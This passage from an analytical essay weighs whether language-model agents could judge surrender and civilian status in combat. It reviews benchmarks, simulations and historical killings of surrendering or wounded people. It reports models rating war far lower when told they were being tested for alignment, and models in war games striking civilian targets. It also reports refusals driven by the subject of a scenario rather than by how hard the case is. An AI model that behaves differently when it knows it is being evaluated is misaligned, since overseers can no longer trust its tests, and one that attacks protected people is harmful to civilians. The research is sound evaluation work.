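The score measures efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best player sets the standard. On each level, the foundation divides that player's number of moves by the model's and squares the result, capping the score at 100 per cent. A model that needs 20 moves where the player needed 10 scores 25 per cent.

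The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, and The Decoder put the best score at 0.37 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. A model would get roughly that score if it solved every level with about a quarter more moves than the person it is compared with, or if it matched that person on most levels and failed the rest.

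Scores also depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it tripled an earlier model's score by letting the model keep its reasoning from previous moves and compress a long history. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

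Some of the progress may come from practice on this kind of puzzle, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, on a private set of similar puzzles, Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's own Fable 5 and a rival model, Kimi K3, and that it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The researcher who built those puzzles thinks the results are consistent with training on puzzles of the same type, though he cannot tell from his test what Anthropic did. Even so, scores rose from under 1 to over 60 per cent in six months, which makes it hard to argue that language models cannot cope with anything new.

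The games differ greatly from combat. Nothing in them changes while the model thinks, no opponent tries to mislead it, and some games let the player undo a move. The player also learns by experimenting, whereas a weapon cannot fire at the man in the grass to find out whether he is wounded. The games do test part of adaptive judgment, because a player has to notice that its idea of the rules is wrong and replace it. But they contain no orders, so they don't test whether a model will depart from an order to serve the order's purpose.

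### Knowing the law of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models know the rules that bind American forces, using 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ran from 81.1 per cent for a small open model to 95.4 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Even the stronger models did worse on questions about the treatment of prisoners and detainees.

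One sample question describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what mainly limits it. The correct option restates the rule against excessive civilian harm. A model can choose it without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive in a particular case. A correct answer also does not show that the model would follow the rule, just as a soldier might pass a written exam and still fire on a surrendering man.

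Models also tend to refuse openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes experiments in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help with violations, such as advice on targeting civilians, and most refused more than 90 per cent of them. These requests were unlawful from the start, whereas the order to attack the squad at the tree line is lawful when the commander gives it, and attacking one man in the squad becomes unlawful when he drops his rifle and clearly surrenders. Published experiments that give a model a lawful order and then change the facts are very hard to find.

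### Plans made from incomplete reports

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a test of language-model agents in unfamiliar battlefield situations. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to draft a commander's plan for each. Military law experts wrote checklists for judging the plans, and three language models marked them.

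Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where the law limited its choices, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent, and the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, at 31 per cent. Models that identified more of the legal limits broke fewer of them, and the researchers concluded that most violations began when a model failed to identify that a rule applied. The smallest models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

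Small models matter because a drone that loses its radio link has to rely on a model that runs on board. The researchers ran the small models on a gaming laptop and compressed them by storing their numbers less precisely, as a designer might do to fit a model into a weapon. At the strongest compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, and it still took about 17 seconds per decision, over the researchers' limit of five. The more capable models ran in data centres, so a weapon could use them only while it had a connection.

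When the researchers then deleted 40 per cent of the sentences in the reports, Opus 4.6's score for the quality of its plans fell from 0.84 out of 1 to 0.74, and when they deleted 60 per cent it fell to 0.52. Contradictions lowered the score more than deletions did. It was 0.48 when the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information with conflicting reports.

Any commander would plan worse after losing most of a report, and the researchers did not give officers the same task. Part of the score also depends on identifying the most important targets, which nobody can do if the sentence about them is missing. The models' behaviour is more worrying than their scores. When information ran short, they did not reliably become cautious or ask for more. If details about nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted,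 they tended to follow one and ignore the other. At the tree line, such an agent might receive "armed male, moving" from a camera and "his hands are up" from a soldier's radio, and write a confident plan based on the camera.

Refusals did not help to identify the doubtful cases. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios. All three leading commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, where the researchers judged the violence and the dilemmas to be comparable. The models apparently refused because of the subject, so an officer could not take such a refusal as a sign that the case was hard.

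Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five that had a reasoning mode. These models often wrote out a check, such as whether the target was a protected site, before choosing a plan. This is an easy way to improve compliance when there is time for the model to reason.

The exact figures in *WARBENCH* deserve some caution. Three of the nine tested models also marked the answers, including their own. In a sample of 27 scenarios, their verdicts matched those of human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time, which is good, but some marks may be wrong. The paper, a preprint, also dates its tests of GPT-5.4 to January and February 2026, before OpenAI had released the model, and does not explain how this was possible.

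The models received all the scenarios as text, but an agent in the field may have to describe the scene itself, and it can get that wrong too. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small commercial models directed a simulated defence against drones, some of which were civilian. Each model confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a civilian drone hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", features that do not distinguish the two. An agent may give a reason for a wrong label, and an operator in a hurry may find that more convincing than the percentage a recogniser gives.

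### When events move on and when only the words change

The situations in *WARBENCH* don't change after a model answers. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models play nations in a simulated conflict lasting 14 turns. A government's decisions about strikes have little in common with a platoon's decisions, but the game shows how models respond as a situation develops. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 30 games each. Llama struck at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its games, and Gemini did so in about one-sixth.

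The models adapted, in a sense, but they accepted more harm to civilians as the conflict went on. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets, such as power stations, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. His death estimates are rough averages from past attacks, and newer models may behave differently.

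A good agent's decisions should depend on the facts and not on the wording. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether wording affected the decisions of 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

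That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian casualties.

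Deciding whether to start a war is very different from deciding whether to hold fire, so the numbers don't carry over, but testers face the same problem. If a model behaves more carefully when its instructions mention a test, an army may approve it on the range and then find that it acts differently in the same kind of situation in the field. Subtler changes can matter too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis scenario, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

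### The Air Force's planning trials

In a 2025 trial near Las Vegas called DASH-2, the US Air Force compared software with human staff at matching aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). But some of the software's plans would not have worked.

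The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A planner would have to know about sensors to spot the mistake. The general did not say how many plans were bad, and he blamed the errors on developers having only two weeks to build the software. The Air Force claimed that in an earlier trial, DASH-1, software made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did.

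The trials are weak evidence about language-model agents, because the published accounts don't identify the kind of AI involved. The Air Force described "AI-enabled microservices", small programs that each do one job, built by six companies and one of its own teams. The general said that developers must make sure "all the right factors are included", which sounds more like Suchman's problem of listing conditions in advance than like an agent reasoning freely. Cloud is also a condition that any planner would expect. The trials show that software can produce plans faster than people can check them, but did not test how the software responds when something unforeseen affects a plan.

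### An agent that interprets too freely

An agent could also fail by departing from its orders too readily. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that the abilities that make agents useful in war also take judgment away from people. She focuses mainly on data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture. This is an early step in the kill chain, the military's term for the process from finding a target to striking it.

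Davidovic first argues that agents can take more initiative than older software, which asks a person for a decision at points its designers fixed in advance. An agent can decide whether it has enough evidence. For example, it might remember that shade from trees once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, and go ahead with a lower level of confidence this time. Even when engineers write down when the agent must consult someone, she says, the language model has to interpret those instructions.

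An agent also breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change. Because it draws on its memory, it may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an officer. The officer then can't tell whether the agent knew something he did not or made a mistake, which is another way an agent can fail without anyone noticing.

Davidovic then requires, as a minimum for human control, that a person's judgment be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. She concludes that agents doing data fusion in lethal operations cannot meet this minimum, since data fusion often determines why a force struck one target and not another. She argues that the judgment people exercise when they design and test an agent is not enough, because the agent's changing goals and memory put the result too far from anything its designers or commanders intended.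 Nor, she argues, could people supervise the agent unaided as it works, because it would process too much too quickly. They would need another AI system to watch it, and that system would also have to interpret.

Armies also train sergeants to work from the purpose of an attack, set their own smaller goals and decide when to radio for advice. According to Davidovic, a sergeant differs from an agent because his judgment is human and someone can hold him responsible for it. An agent that recognised surrender better than any sergeant would still fall short of her minimum. Her argument will not persuade people who judge weapons only by how many protected people they kill.

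Her claim that an agent must interpret its own limits also doesn't hold for every design. An engineer can put some limits outside the language model, such as a switch that an officer must press before a weapon fires, or a boundary that the weapon physically cannot cross. However the agent interprets its instructions, it cannot operate the switch. But the switch controls only the last step, so if the agent leaves the raised hands out of its summary, the officer will press it without knowing about them. Stricter limits also bring back some of the rigidity of a fixed program, since an agent that may not change the plan cannot adapt it when a family arrives.

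Davidovic's examples are mostly hypothetical. She models them on Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, but says there is no public evidence that it runs on a language model. She has better evidence of where the US military is heading. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the military promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and she also cites its use of language models in that year's war with Iran. Both philosophers and Anthropic, one of the companies that build the models, have raised doubts about whether such systems are ready for lethal decisions.

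### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question was at issue in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic had already supplied its Claude models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but it refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive wrote that today's leading systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on for the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. He also wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

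According to Amodei, the Pentagon did not take up the offer and would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed the two restrictions. He says it also threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a risk to the military supply chain, and to force the change under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. As Amodei describes it, the Pentagon's position leaves the military to decide when a model is reliable enough, much as Wood leaves the commander to decide whether a limited weapon suits a mission. It does not dispute that the models are unreliable.

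Amodei's statement includes no test results for the models or the soldiers. His confidence in troops' everyday judgment is hard to reconcile with the staged shootings in which seven of 24 trainees shot at least one unarmed person, though they had not yet taken the course. His view of the models fits better with *WARBENCH*, where even the best model broke the law at about one in twelve of the points where the law applied. Models have improved since February, at least at unfamiliar puzzles. Before putting a newer model in a weapon, an army would have to test whether it would stop to question a camera report that contradicts a soldier's.

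## Soldiers' decisions over surrender, feigned incapacity and civilians: combat cases

People in simulators and training exercises could assume that nobody would die. Combat adds real fear and an enemy who is trying to deceive, but the evidence from it is poorer and usually consists of an army's inquiry into its own soldiers, a leaked log or a participant's memory.

### Surrenders that soldiers misread or refused

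British paratroopers attacked the Argentine garrison at Goose Green, in the Falkland Islands, on 28 May 1982. During the fighting Lieutenant Jim Barry, a 24-year-old platoon commander, believed that the Argentines facing him wanted to surrender and went forward to accept. He died in the firing that followed. Major Chris Keeble, who had taken over the battalion when its commander died, told a television reporter within hours that the Argentines had shown the white flag and then fought on, according to a June 1982 report by the New Zealand Press Association. If Keeble was right, Barry's death was a case of perfidy.

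ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces, gives another explanation. The Argentines thought Barry was coming to surrender, Barry thought they were surrendering, and British fire from nearby Darwin Hill added to the confusion. If so, nobody lied. A white flag is a request for a parley and does not show which side intends to give up, so each side could have thought the other was surrendering. Both accounts depend on what people saw or heard during the battle, and Barry, who could best have explained his decision, was killed.

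Despite his anger, Keeble used the same signal, sending two captured Argentine sergeants forward under a flag of truce with an appeal to the garrison's commander. About a thousand men surrendered.

On 22 February 2007 in Iraq, an American Apache helicopter with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 attacked a dump truck carrying two men whom the Americans linked to a mortar attack near Baghdad. The men got out, and the crew reported to its headquarters that they wanted to surrender. Headquarters replied that a lawyer had advised that the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", according to a leaked log quoted in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011). The crew then killed both men.

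The longer extract in Common Dreams (2010) records that after the crew reported the surrender, the men got back into the truck and drove north. The crew then received clearance to attack, missed with a missile, and saw the men run for shelter. Article 41 withdraws protection from someone who tries to escape, so a lawyer might have defended the attack on that ground. The log records a different justification, which a military-law expert consulted by the Guardian questioned (Leigh, 2010). Article 41 does not make protection depend on whether the attacker can collect prisoners. It even requires captors who cannot evacuate the people in their power to release them.

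We Are The Mighty, a military history and entertainment site, reports that the same battalion dealt with this problem in 1991 by holding its fire when Iraqi tank crews showed flags of surrender, so that American ground troops could take them prisoner. It is unclear whether any troops could have reached the truck in 2007. The 2007 crew passed the decision to someone else, as a well-designed machine would, but that person made the wrong decision, or at least gave a bad reason for it.

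The most thoroughly investigated case is the killing of three Israeli hostages by Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, on 15 December 2023. The soldiers had been sent to clear the district of Hamas fighters. Fabian (2023) reported in *Initial IDF probe*, for The Times of Israel, that the army had not considered that hostages might be walking around there. Yotam Haim, Samar Talalka and Alon Lulu Shamriz had escaped from their captors. They came out of a building several dozen metres from a soldier's position, shirtless, one with a white cloth on a stick. The soldier took this for a trap, fired at once and shouted "terrorists!" to the others. He killed two of the men, and Haim fled inside.

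Commanders then ordered the soldiers to hold their fire until they could identify the third man. About 15 minutes later the battalion commander heard shouts for help in Hebrew, repeated the order and called to Haim to come towards him. Haim came out, and two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead. This account comes from the final findings of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023). The commander had adapted to the situation soon enough that Haim could have been saved, but his order did not reach two of the soldiers, and his call had brought Haim into the open.

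Warnings had appeared for five days. On 10 December soldiers found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, next to a Hamas member's identity card, and took it for a lure. The same day, soldiers in a gun battle heard shouts of "help" and "hostages" from inside a building. They suspected a trick like ones they had met before, withdrew, and directed tanks and helicopters to fire at the building. On 14 December a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on another building, but nearby were blue barrels, which were often found at booby-trapped sites. Each interpretation was reasonable by itself, but together they made it almost impossible for the hostages to get a message through, because a good trick would look the same as a real plea for help.

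Herzi Halevi, then Israel's chief of staff, concluded that the deaths were preventable and involved no malice. The men were not moving threateningly and held a white flag, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. *Battalion chief told hostage to approach* (Fabian, 2023) reported that the army did not expect to dismiss or try any of the soldiers.

The official account of visibility changed. An early version described broad daylight and good viewing conditions, according to Israel National News, but the final findings described the first soldier's view as limited. The army's spokesman also said that this soldier truthfully reported the white flag after the shooting. The published findings do not make clear whether he saw it before he fired. If he did, his limited view explains little about why he fired.

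Straight after the shooting, the army sent its troops new instructions saying that escaped hostages might approach them and that they should look out for Hebrew speech, raised hands and clothing. Correcting soldiers' expectations with a paragraph of text is much quicker than collecting pictures and retraining an image recogniser. A language-model agent could be given the same paragraph.

### What expecting a trick does to a white cloth

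The soldiers in Shejaiya had reasons to be suspicious. The army said that Hamas had tried to lure them into ambushes and that several people who looked like unarmed civilians had turned out to be suicide bombers. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show how much such suspicion matters.

In an invented example, soldiers meet 1,000 people, of whom 500 are hostile. Half of the other 500, or 250 people, show a white cloth honestly, and 2 per cent of the hostile people, or 10, show one as a trick. Of the 260 people with a cloth, about 4 per cent are therefore hostile. If the soldiers believe that 40 per cent of hostile people use this trick, they will expect 200 of every 450 people with a cloth to be hostile, and will put the chance that any one of them is hostile at 44 per cent.

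Before anyone showed a cloth, the chance was 50 per cent. A soldier who believes that 40 per cent of enemies fake surrender therefore learns almost nothing from the cloth, while one who believes that 2 per cent do learns nearly everything he needs. The general rule is

odds after seeing the cloth = odds before × (share of hostile people who show one ÷ share of others who show one).

With even odds at the start, the result is 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 for the trusting soldier and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for the suspicious one.

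A soldier is right to be suspicious if tricks really are that common, but he rarely has a way to find out. News of a feigned surrender that killed a comrade spreads through a battalion in hours, while nobody spreads word of the prisoners who gave no trouble. If the true rate were 2 per cent, a few vivid cases could easily lead a soldier to estimate 40 per cent.

A soldier's belief about who is in the area matters as much as his belief about how often hostile people fake surrender. The Israeli army said it had identified no Palestinian civilians in Shejaiya in the preceding days. If a soldier assumes that 950 of the 1,000 people are hostile, then even if only 2 per cent of those fake surrender, he should expect 19 false white cloths and only 25 honest ones. The chance that a person carrying one is hostile rises to 43 per cent. If he also believes that many hostile people fake surrender, it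 rises to 94 per cent. He would then shoot at almost every white cloth with a clear conscience, and his reasoning from those two assumptions would be sound.

By the same arithmetic, a second look is valuable. The hostages had taken off their shirts, so a soldier could see that they wore no explosive vests. Suppose half of the honest people with a cloth do this and only a tenth of the tricksters. Of the suspicious soldier's 200 tricksters and 250 honest people, 20 and 125 would be shirtless, so the chance that a shirtless person is hostile is 14 per cent, down from 44 per cent before the soldier noticed. Even a soldier who believes that tricks are common could make this lower estimate if he waited long enough to notice the bare chests, which is roughly what Halevi meant when he asked for a moment of examination before firing.

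If the estimated probability that the bearer is a threat is 44 per cent, the legal presumption of civilian status protects him, because he is more likely to be harmless than not. At 94 per cent, the presumption might no longer protect him. Neither figure matters on Heller's reading of the rule on surrender, but Sparrow's reading would let soldiers act if they reasonably believe they are being tricked.

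One argument for Heller's stricter reading is that shooting at people who show white cloths makes the cloths a less reliable sign of surrender. If fear of being shot cut the number of genuine uses from 250 to 50 while false uses stayed at 10, the false share would rise from 4 to 17 per cent.

### The wounded man in the Fallujah mosque

In Fallujah, Iraq, in November 2004, American Marines had learned to expect tricks involving the wounded and the dead. Before the assault, commanders told them they could use deadly force against men of military age whom they judged to have hostile intent, even if the men had not fired first, according to CBS News' *No Charges In Fallujah Shooting*. On 12 November Marines attacked a mosque, killed ten insurgents and wounded five. They disarmed the wounded men, and a Navy medic bandaged them. The area was still dangerous and American casualties had priority,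 so the five stayed in the mosque overnight. The next day the Marines heard that insurgents might have reoccupied it, and a different squad went in.

The cameraman Kevin Sites arrived with another squad shortly afterwards and later described the scene to the battalion in *Open Letter to Devil Dogs of the 3.1* (Sites, 2004). One of the five wounded men appeared to be dead and three were bleeding from new gunshot wounds. When a lieutenant asked whether the men had been armed, a Marine shrugged. Sites saw no weapons. Then a Marine shouted that one of the men was faking death, raised his rifle and killed him. Sites was filming in the same room and saw the man breathe but not otherwise move. The Marine walked past the fifth man, who was moving under a blanket and trying to talk. Sites told the Marines that these were the wounded from the day before, and the one who had fired said he hadn't known.

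The Marine had a recent reason to be afraid. He had been wounded in the face the day before, and a booby-trapped body had killed another man in his unit, according to HeraldNet's *Marine shooting scrutinized*. Sites also mentions a report that a booby trap a block from the mosque had killed one Marine and wounded five. The Marine's superiors had warned him about booby-trapped bodies and insurgents who faked death, according to a spokesman's statement in JURIST's *Marine cleared in shooting of unarmed Iraqi* (2005).

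Those warnings covered two dangers that call for different responses. Shooting a man who is pretending to be dead may stop him from throwing a grenade, but it does not disarm a bomb under a body. Staying away from the body is better protection against a bomb. Sites points out that the Marines were also trained to search fighters for weapons after disabling them, which the squad inside had not done before he arrived.

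In May 2005 Major General Richard Natonski cleared a Marine corporal who had been filmed killing an Iraqi insurgent in a Fallujah mosque. The corporal admitted killing three men there because he believed they were a threat. Investigators interviewed 22 Marines and examined ballistics tests, autopsy reports and an enhanced copy of the video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Review Clears Marine Who Was Filmed Killing Iraqi Insurgent*. Natonski accepted that the video did not prove the man was dangerous, but held that the corporal could reasonably have assumed he was, because the man's left arm was hidden behind his head and insurgents often feigned death. Dworkin (2005) explains in *No Charges over Shooting in Fallujah Mosque* that the law permits force when a wounded enemy may still be able to attack.

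Natonski's test is for whether a Marine deserves punishment, and a Marine can pass it after misjudging a situation. The corporal very probably misread the man, since other Marines had disarmed and bandaged the man a day earlier. Counting only violations of the rules of engagement will therefore miss some misjudgments. Sites and Natonski also disagree about the evidence. Sites found it hard to explain why the corporal felt threatened by a motionless man and ignored the one who was moving, and Natonski's reported reasons do not address that.

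As in Shejaiya, others in the same force already had information that could have prevented the shooting. The squad that took the mosque on Friday knew the wounded men were harmless, but the squad that entered on Saturday apparently did not.

### A crowd, a car and a child

On 3 April 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Chris Hughes led soldiers of the US 101st Airborne Division through Najaf, in southern Iraq, to meet Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's most senior Shia cleric. The Americans wanted his cooperation. An angry crowd blocked the street, apparently believing that the soldiers had come to seize the Imam Ali shrine. Hughes told his men to kneel on one knee, point their weapons at the ground and smile. He then had them back away, and nobody fired.

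Hughes worked out why the people were angry and changed what his soldiers were doing so that the crowd could see they meant no harm. He also gave up the immediate task of reaching the cleric's house, because pressing on would have defeated the purpose of going. His response, which television crews filmed, fits the definition of adaptive judgment almost exactly. It may also have needed luck, since one gunman in the crowd could have killed several kneeling soldiers, and people would now cite the decision as a blunder. Later that month, soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division fired into a crowd outside a school in Fallujah and killed 17 people by Human Rights Watch's count. The soldiers said someone had shot at them first, which the protesters denied.

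Soldiers have less time to decide at checkpoints. They are supposed to warn drivers with signs, signals and warning shots before firing at a car, but a driver may miss the sign, or mistake a warning shot for an attack and speed up. On 29 March 2003 a bomber in a taxi killed four American soldiers near Najaf. Two days later, a vehicle full of women and children did not stop at a checkpoint in the same region, and soldiers fired on it. The Pentagon said that the soldiers had fired warning shots and that seven people had died. William Branigin, a Washington Post reporter travelling with the unit, reported ten dead, and heard the captain blame his platoon leader over the radio for killing a family by not firing a warning shot soon enough.

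In March 2005, American soldiers on the road to Baghdad airport shot and killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer escorting a freed hostage by car. The American inquiry concluded that the soldiers had followed their rules of engagement. The Italian inquiry disputed the American account of the car's speed, criticised the lack of warning signs, and attributed the shooting partly to stress and inexperience.

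A car that fails to stop at a checkpoint is unlikely to carry a bomb, because bombs are so rare. If one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, and the bomber and 2 per cent of harmless drivers fail to stop, about 200 harmless cars will keep coming along with the bomber. Each of those cars then has about a half per cent chance of carrying the bomb. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces in Afghanistan, said in 2010 that his troops had shot an amazing number of people in such encounters and that, as far as he knew, none had turned out to be a threat. Soldiers still have a few seconds to decide, and they know what happened to the four men at the other checkpoint.

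Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, describes an encounter with a possible child scout in *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team was hiding on a mountainside in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six came up from a village with some goats. She walked slowly around the soldiers and kept looking at them. They suspected that she was scouting for the Taliban but let her go. Fighters arrived soon afterwards, and the gunfire brought out a crowd of villagers, so the team had to call for extraction. The Rangers later realised that the chirping they had taken for her whistling to the goats came from a radio.

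Scharre argues that the law allowed his team to shoot the girl, because she was taking part in hostilities, and that a robot programmed to follow the law perfectly would have done so. None of his team suggested shooting her. His legal claim is open to dispute, since the soldiers could have stopped and searched such a small child. They had not yet identified the radio, so the case doesn't show soldiers sparing a confirmed lookout. It is better evidence that soldiers may bring their own limits to the field, beyond those in their orders and, on Scharre's reading, the law. Their restraint ended the mission and could have got them killed.

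Scharre also describes a later occasion when he aimed his rifle at a man with goats whom he suspected of reporting the team's position by radio. The man then began to sing, which no order or list of indicators would have included. Scharre thought it unlikely that anyone would sing a military report, and took his finger off the trigger.

### When every report agrees

In August 2009, Ray Ramos led a platoon of Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the twentieth hour of a 27-hour firefight, after his men had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded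 two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

In this case three reports agreed and all of them misled him, though nobody ignored a warning. Agreement of this kind produces the confidence that Kahneman and Klein warn about. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the odds are even that the enemy is at a certain spot, and each report is nine times as likely if he is there as if he is not. If the three reports are independent, the odds become 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, a probability above 99 per cent. If all three come from one glimpse of movement, the second and third add nothing, the odds are 9 to 1, and there is a one-in-ten chance of shooting at somebody else. The Ranger reports were probably somewhere in between. The intercepts led everyone to expect the enemy, and that expectation may have influenced what the snipers and gunners thought they saw.

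Ramos concludes that machines should advise in close ground combat but never make the lethal decision. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. His story is awkward support for leaving the decision to people, because an experienced leader with good equipment and elite soldiers still chose wrongly. What happened after the mistake supports him better, since a panicked radio call alerted him almost at once and he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. But the call was possible because the people under fire were Americans with a radio, and a surrendering enemy or a family in a field could not have made it.

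### Two survivors on an overturned boat

Noise, fear and haste explain much of what went wrong in these ground cases, but very little of the killing of two men in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025. The United States had begun attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) quotes government officials who said that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had signed an order to sink such boats, destroy their cargo and kill their crews. Admiral Frank Bradley directed the attack from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. The first missile set the boat on fire and it capsized. Two of the 11 people aboard climbed onto the upturned hull.

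Bradley had about 45 minutes, video from an aircraft overhead and a military lawyer to consult. He then ordered a second missile, which killed the two men, and two more that sank the wreck.

People who have seen the video, or heard Bradley's briefings, disagree about what the men were doing. Five people familiar with the briefings told The Intercept that the men were waving for help or rescue, or to surrender. Others thought they might have been signalling to fellow traffickers, according to the New York Times account in Raw Story's *Boaters slain in 'double tap' strike were surrendering*. Lawmakers who watched the recording told the Washington Post that the men were trying to turn the boat upright (Vazquez and Robertson, *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip narco-boat, lawmakers say*). A source told ABC News (2025) that the men were salvaging drugs and might have been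 in contact with other boats, and that commanders therefore judged them "still in the fight". One lawmaker replied that there was no radio and hardly any boat.

The reasons given for the second strike also vary. A US official said that Bradley did not regard the waving as a "two-arm surrender". AP's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors, still launched follow-on strike* (2025) cites people who said the purpose was to sink the vessel. Bradley also told Congress that the men could have floated to safety and gone back to trafficking, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*.

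Just Security's legal analysis rejects all of these arguments. The men did not need to surrender or make any gesture, because the law protects shipwrecked people who do nothing hostile. The Pentagon's manual calls an attack on such people "dishonorable and inhumane". The argument that the men might have floated to safety would remove protection from every shipwrecked sailor, including Americans. A commentary on the Second Geneva Convention, which covers war at sea, adds that forces attacking a small vessel with few people aboard can, and therefore must, watch for the moment when those people stop fighting. Wood's claim that an attacker's duties depend on what he could have known therefore counts against Bradley, who could see the hull for 45 minutes. Just Security also argues, as many other lawyers do, that there was no armed conflict with the traffickers, which would make even the first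 missile unlawful.

Members of Congress drew different conclusions from the video. Jim Himes and Adam Smith, both Democrats, said that the men had no means to move and were no threat. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, called all four strikes lawful and said that he would have given the same orders. But another Republican, Don Bacon, told CNN that the men had posed no imminent threat, as DW reported. The Washington Post had written that Hegseth gave a spoken order to kill everybody on board, but members of both parties said that Bradley denied receiving such an order, according to the BBC's FitzGerald and Drenon.

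Bradley also told lawmakers that his legal adviser had found the second strike lawful and that, after some initial debate, nobody in the room objected. Her advice is not public. A former official told the Washington Post that some of the uniformed staff who watched the strike, or saw the briefing slides later, were disturbed by it. If anyone in the room was disturbed at the time but kept quiet, Bradley had no warning of it, just as an operator has none when a machine fails silently.

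This case counts against the idea that it is always better to act on an order's purpose. If the purpose was to kill the crew, a commander who reasoned carefully from it would conclude that the two survivors should be killed too. A fixed rule against attacking shipwrecked people would have protected them better than reflection did. Six weeks later American forces rescued two survivors of another strike and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. An official briefed on the campaign took this as proof that the military knew the September killings were wrong, though commanders may have changed their practice for other reasons.

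Even the initial decision to attack is hard to check. Just Security notes that 21 per cent of the vessels the US Coast Guard stopped off Venezuela between September 2024 and October 2025 carried no drugs. The Coast Guard learns this by searching the boats, whereas a missile usually destroys the evidence that would reveal a mistake.

### Which decisions leave a record

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, partly because of how they became public. A cameraman happened to be in the mosque, the Apache log leaked, and Ramos and Scharre chose to write about their own experiences. The Israeli army learned whom it had shot in Shejaiya because Haim shouted in Hebrew and the commander became suspicious. If three Palestinians had walked out of that building with the same white cloth, the army might well have counted them as fighters, since it was reporting that everyone its troops saw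 there in civilian clothes belonged to Hamas.

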